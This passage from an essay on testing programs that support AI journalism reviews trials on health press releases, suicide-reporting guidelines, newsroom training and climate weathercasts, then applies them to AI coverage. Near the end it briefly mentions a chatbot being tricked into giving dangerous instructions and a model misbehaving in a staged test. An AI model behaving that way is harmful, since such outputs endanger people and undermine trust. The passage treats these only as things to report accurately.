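Coders would also need to assess the articles without knowing who paid for them, so researchers would first remove each article's byline, outlet name and any funding credit. The coders could record each article's subject, sources, number of factual errors and use of evidence about any risk. They should code articles by everyone in the newsroom, because a good fellow may also improve colleagues' work. Coding a few thousand articles would cost far less than the $10 million Tarbell plans to give away, but outsiders could not run most of these tests without Tarbell's application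 records.

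## What trials with journalists on health, suicide and climate found

Nobody has run controlled tests of the programs that support AI reporting, but researchers have tested ways of changing news coverage of health, suicide and climate change. Their results suggest how much such efforts can achieve.

### Exaggeration in health press releases

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where exaggeration in health news begins. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 resulting news stories.

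They looked for advice more direct than the journal article's, causal claims stronger than the article's when the research had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from animal or cell research. Because they used the article as the baseline, they did not count any exaggeration already in it.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
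|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These gaps are large, but they don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A study that links wine to cancer may tempt a press officer and a reporter to overstate it in the same way, even if the reporter never sees the release.

Press releases with exaggeration did not clearly get more coverage. News outlets covered 59 percent of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52 percent of those without it. The gap was also about 7 points for the other two types of exaggeration, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. But the margins of error were wide enough to include an advantage of 20 points, so press officers who believe that exaggeration increases coverage could still be right.

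### Editing the releases at random

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether the wording of press releases affects news stories. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases just before publication. For a random selection of these, the researchers suggested changes that made the headline and main claims match the evidence. If a study had found only a correlation, for example, they suggested changing "increases" to "may increase". For another random selection, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause. Some releases received both kinds of suggestion, and a control group received an irrelevant one, such as "drink" instead of "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion. Coders then read 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to.

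The table shows the share of stories that met each standard. The first two columns of figures compare the randomly assigned groups, and the last two compare releases by their final wording, which was not randomly assigned.

| News stories with | Change suggested | No change suggested | Release met the standard | Release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
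| Main claims that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Among the randomized comparisons, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. Oddly, the improvement came entirely from releases that received both suggestions. When the researchers suggested only changes to the claims, 49 percent of news headlines matched the evidence, slightly fewer than in the control group.

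The random comparisons show small effects partly because the groups' final releases were so similar. Many drafts were already careful, and press offices rejected about 40 percent of the suggested statements about cause. Such a statement appeared in 40 percent of the releases for which the researchers had planned to suggest one, and in 17 percent of the others. The releases therefore differed by 23 points, and the news by 5 points. Dividing 5 by 23, much as the persuasion rate corrects for exposure, gives an effect of about 22 points for a release that contains the statement. That is close to the 20-point gap in the last two columns, which suggests that reporters copy caveats from releases about a fifth of the time. The 5-point difference could still be due to chance.

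Caution did not seem to reduce coverage of the universities' and journals' press releases. Outlets covered 55 percent of them whether or not Adams and colleagues had suggested more careful claims.

Press offices had also begun to change without being asked. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10 percent of releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about causation, compared with more than 30 percent of the drafts sent to the trial. The offices that volunteered may have been unusually careful, or may have written more carefully because they knew researchers would read the drafts.

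### Guidelines on reporting suicide

Prominent or detailed reports of a suicide can lead to imitation, while stories about people who survived a crisis may prevent deaths. Journalists in many countries therefore have guidelines to leave out the method, avoid simplistic explanations for the death and tell readers where to find help.

Austria's guidelines were introduced in 1987 after a steep rise in suicides on the Vienna subway. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) describes how a working group negotiated an agreement with the media to stop reporting such cases. Suicides fell by 75 percent in the second half of that year and stayed low for five years. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that suicides and attempts together fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to three in the second. However, the guidelines were introduced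 at a peak, and unusually high numbers often fall without any intervention.

Researchers later studied suicides in the whole of Austria with an interrupted time series. This method uses many measurements from before a change to estimate what would have happened without it. A simple version is

Y = b0 + b1t + b2A + b3A(t − t0)

Here Y is the number of suicides in year t, t0 is the year the guidelines began, and A is 0 before that year and 1 afterwards. b1 is the existing trend, b2 is the sudden change in level, and b3 is the change in the trend. This method is better than comparing the averages before and after the guidelines because it does not credit them with a decline that had already started. But it can't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of anything else that changed at the same time, such as the treatment of depression.

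The Austrian researchers estimated that the guidelines prevented 81 suicides a year (range 13 to 149). The fall in suicides was concentrated in the region where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This regional pattern is better evidence that the guidelines worked than the national total is, because a change in medical care would probably have affected all regions.

Later studies elsewhere have been less encouraging. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, combined 15 studies from 11 countries and found clear improvement on three of 13 recommendations. After guidelines came out, stories were 56 percent more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, 33 percent more likely to leave out the method and 16 percent more likely to avoid reducing a death to a single cause.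 If 45 percent of stories had left out the method before, about 60 percent would afterwards. The result on single causes is the least certain, because the pattern across studies suggests that small studies with disappointing results may be missing.

All 14 studies of reporting quality compared stories from before and after the guidelines, so they share the weaknesses of that design. Only three studies counted deaths. Their combined estimate was a suicide rate 3 percent lower after guidelines, with a range from 16 percent lower to 11 percent higher.

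Changes in reporting are hard to interpret, as a Canadian study of suicide coverage shows. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 450 Toronto articles from before a campaign of forums, guidelines and informal talks with 218 from after it. The share that mentioned the suicide method fell from 53 to 18 percent, and the share that listed sources of help rose from 1 to 28 percent. But the share that gave simplistic explanations also rose, from 9 to 21 percent. Monthly suicides fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

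The share of articles about a particular person's death or suicidal thoughts fell from 78 percent before the campaign to 34 percent afterwards. Reporters have little reason to mention a suicide method in an article about health policy, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of stories rather than the way they were written.

Canadian journalists had published their own guidelines in 2014, in which they denied that press reports lead to imitation and advised reporters to "cover suicides the same way they cover murders". Sinyor and colleagues found no reduction in harmful content immediately after the guidelines appeared. Scotti Requena and colleagues think guidelines work better when journalists help write them, but journalists may use that role to reject the experts' advice.

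### Training newsrooms

Reporters may never read a guideline, so some researchers have tried training them. In *News for life*, Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr invited 63 German newsrooms in 2019 to take online training built around a short video by an expert on suicide, and 22 took part. The researchers then coded 4,015 articles published between December 2018 and March 2020.

Across all 63 newsrooms, the number of stories that gave a suicide's method or location fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But the newsrooms that took part did not differ significantly from the 41 that declined. The training may have influenced other newsrooms indirectly, but a simpler explanation is that something else caused the fall. Before the first round, the number of such stories had been rising by about 0.5 percent a day, fast enough to more than double in six months, so it may just have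 returned to normal.

Arendt and colleagues then concluded that the training had reduced spikes, meaning days with unusually many harmful stories. The newsrooms that took part had four of the 13 spikes before the training and four of the 19 afterwards. The paper reports a P value of 0.019 from McNemar's test, which is meant for matched pairs, but the spikes were not matched. Fisher's exact test, a standard test of whether the share changed, gives a P value of about 0.68, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

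The paper also estimates that 17 fewer people died by suicide in the states with trained local newsrooms. There is little reason to credit the training for this without evidence that those newsrooms' stories changed.

The paper describes an earlier experiment with a better result. Journalism students who saw the guidelines, especially as a video, wrote more responsible stories in an exercise. Students in an experiment don't have an editor, a deadline or a rival publishing the same details, so training could teach reporters what to do without changing what their outlets publish.

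Many evaluations measure only what participants learn. *Effectiveness of a Malaysian Media Intervention Workshop* describes a short-term evaluation of journalists' awareness and knowledge, with no control group. In Bangladesh, health organisations held workshops in 2018 and invited ten media companies. *Suicide in Bangladesh* reports "no visible impact", but this is the researchers' judgment rather than the result of a trial.

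### Climate stories for television weathercasters

Climate Matters, an American program, gives television weathercasters free graphics and explanations each week that connect climate change to weather in their own cities. The organisers first surveyed weathercasters and found that many wanted to cover the subject but had no time to research it, no suitable graphics and too little access to information they trusted. Climate Central, a non-profit, and George Mason University developed the program, and partners including NASA and the American Meteorological Society later joined.

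The work with weathercasters began with Jim Gandy, who broadcast 13 climate stories over a year in Columbia, South Carolina. *Climate Change Education Through TV Weathercasts* (Zhao, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,068 local news viewers beforehand and 502 of them again a year later. Viewers of Gandy's station had moved further toward the scientific view than viewers of rival stations. However, people had chosen their own station, and more than half missed the second survey.

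Weathercasters across the country broadcast 69 climate stories in 2014 and 3,535 in 2019, according to Myers, Maibach and colleagues in *Impact of the Climate Matters Program on Public Understanding of Climate Change*. Climate Matters had 797 participants by 2019, so each broadcast an average of only four or five stories that year. Maibach, Cullen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving public understanding of climate change by supporting weathercasters*, counted 5,672 stories in 2021. There was no control group of weathercasters who went without the program's material, and interest in climate change may have grown anyway. But the program removed obstacles that weathercasters themselves had named, so at least some of the growth was probably due to it.

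In *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters Enhances Public Understanding of Climate Change*, Feygina, Myers and colleagues (2020) tested the stories on viewers by randomly assigning 1,200 people in Chicago and Miami to watch a local weathercaster present either three short climate reports or three ordinary forecasts. On 11-point scales, the climate reports raised certainty that climate change is happening by 0.33 points, concern by 0.45 and people's sense that they understood the subject by 0.58. Liberals and conservatives responded similarly. The researchers count 12 of 13 outcomes as affected, but four of these met only a looser than usual standard of statistical significance. Participants answered immediately after watching, and several of the researchers worked for the organisations behind the program.

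An earlier experiment, which showed viewers a single climate video during a heat wave, found no average effect on how risky they thought global warming was. Only people who liked the weathercaster became more worried.

In ordinary life the effect seems to be tiny. Myers and colleagues combined records of the stories with 20 national surveys of 23,635 people. Where local coverage was about one standard deviation higher, people's certainty that climate change was happening was about 0.05 points higher on a nine-point scale, or roughly 0.02 standard deviations. They were no more likely to remember a weathercaster discussing the subject, and the link was no stronger among people who followed the forecast closely. These two results make it less likely that the broadcasts caused the difference.

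Increases in coverage may not last, either. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026) reports that climate coverage fell 14 percent worldwide in 2025, and that the three big American broadcast networks cut climate airtime 35 percent. Local weathercasters might keep up their climate coverage better than national networks, because their material is free and the forecast is on every day.

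### What carries over to AI

Experiments on health, suicide and climate news had several advantages that a similar effort on AI would lack.

| Subject | Agreement among experts | Desired reporting | Outcome to measure | Sources' commercial interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health press releases | Strong: correlation alone doesn't prove cause | Very clear: wording that fits the study | Wording of stories | Moderate: universities and journals want publicity |
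| Suicide | Strong on leaving out methods | Clear on most points | Content of stories; deaths, which are hard to attribute | Small |
| Climate change | Strong on its reality and human cause | Clear on basic facts | Number of stories; viewers' beliefs | Large in the energy industry, small among weather agencies |
| Advanced AI | Strong on some test results, weak on the chance of catastrophe | Clear for single claims, disputed for the overall picture | Errors and caveats in stories; no agreed correct level of worry | Very large: companies are the main sources and subjects |

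Expert disagreement about AI risk affects what can count as success. When Climate Matters made viewers more certain that the climate is changing, researchers could call that better understanding because the belief is true. They could not say the same of an AI program that raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction from 10 to 20 percent. They could fairly test whether readers know that a model misbehaved in a staged test rather than in public use. This is also a more realistic goal, since visitors to the German news site learned facts from a story but hardly changed their opinions.

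Some reporters include opposing views even when experts agree. In a 2017 survey of 480 American weathercasters, 35 percent said they included an opposing view always or most of the time when they covered climate change. Reporters briefed on AI risk will probably look for a sceptic too, and they have a better reason to do so, because experts agree less on most questions about the future of AI.

The agreement that Viennese newspapers made to stop covering certain deaths would be a bad model for AI, because the public needs to know about serious incidents. A narrower rule might carry over, under which reporters could describe how someone tricked a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions but would not print the exact words that worked. Experts could probably agree on this rule, and researchers could easily check whether reporters followed it.

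The evidence from Climate Matters for supplying material is stronger than the evidence from the German study for training. Many AI reporters lack time and technical knowledge, and they could use a chart comparing a new model with its predecessors on the same tests. But weathercasters already had a daily slot for the graphics and trusted the agencies behind them. The evening news has no such slot for AI, and reporters would have good reason to be wary of charts from an AI company or a group that campaigns on AI risk.

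The health trial is the easiest to adapt to AI coverage. A press release about an AI system could state who ran the tests, how often the reported behaviour occurred and whether the researchers had set up the situation to provoke it. AI companies have more reason than universities to refuse such caveats, because their announcements also reach investors and customers, so universities and independent testing groups would be more likely partners. Researchers could also avoid needing permission by sending the caveats directly to randomly chosen reporters.

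Suppose partners accepted 59 percent of the suggested caveats, as the health press offices did with statements about cause, and reporters used a fifth of those. About 12 percent of stories in the treated group would then contain a caveat, compared with perhaps 1 percent in the control group. Researchers could reliably detect that difference with about 75 stories in each group, each about a different announcement. If only half of the announcements received coverage, researchers would need about 300 announcements in total, nearly the same number as in the health trial.
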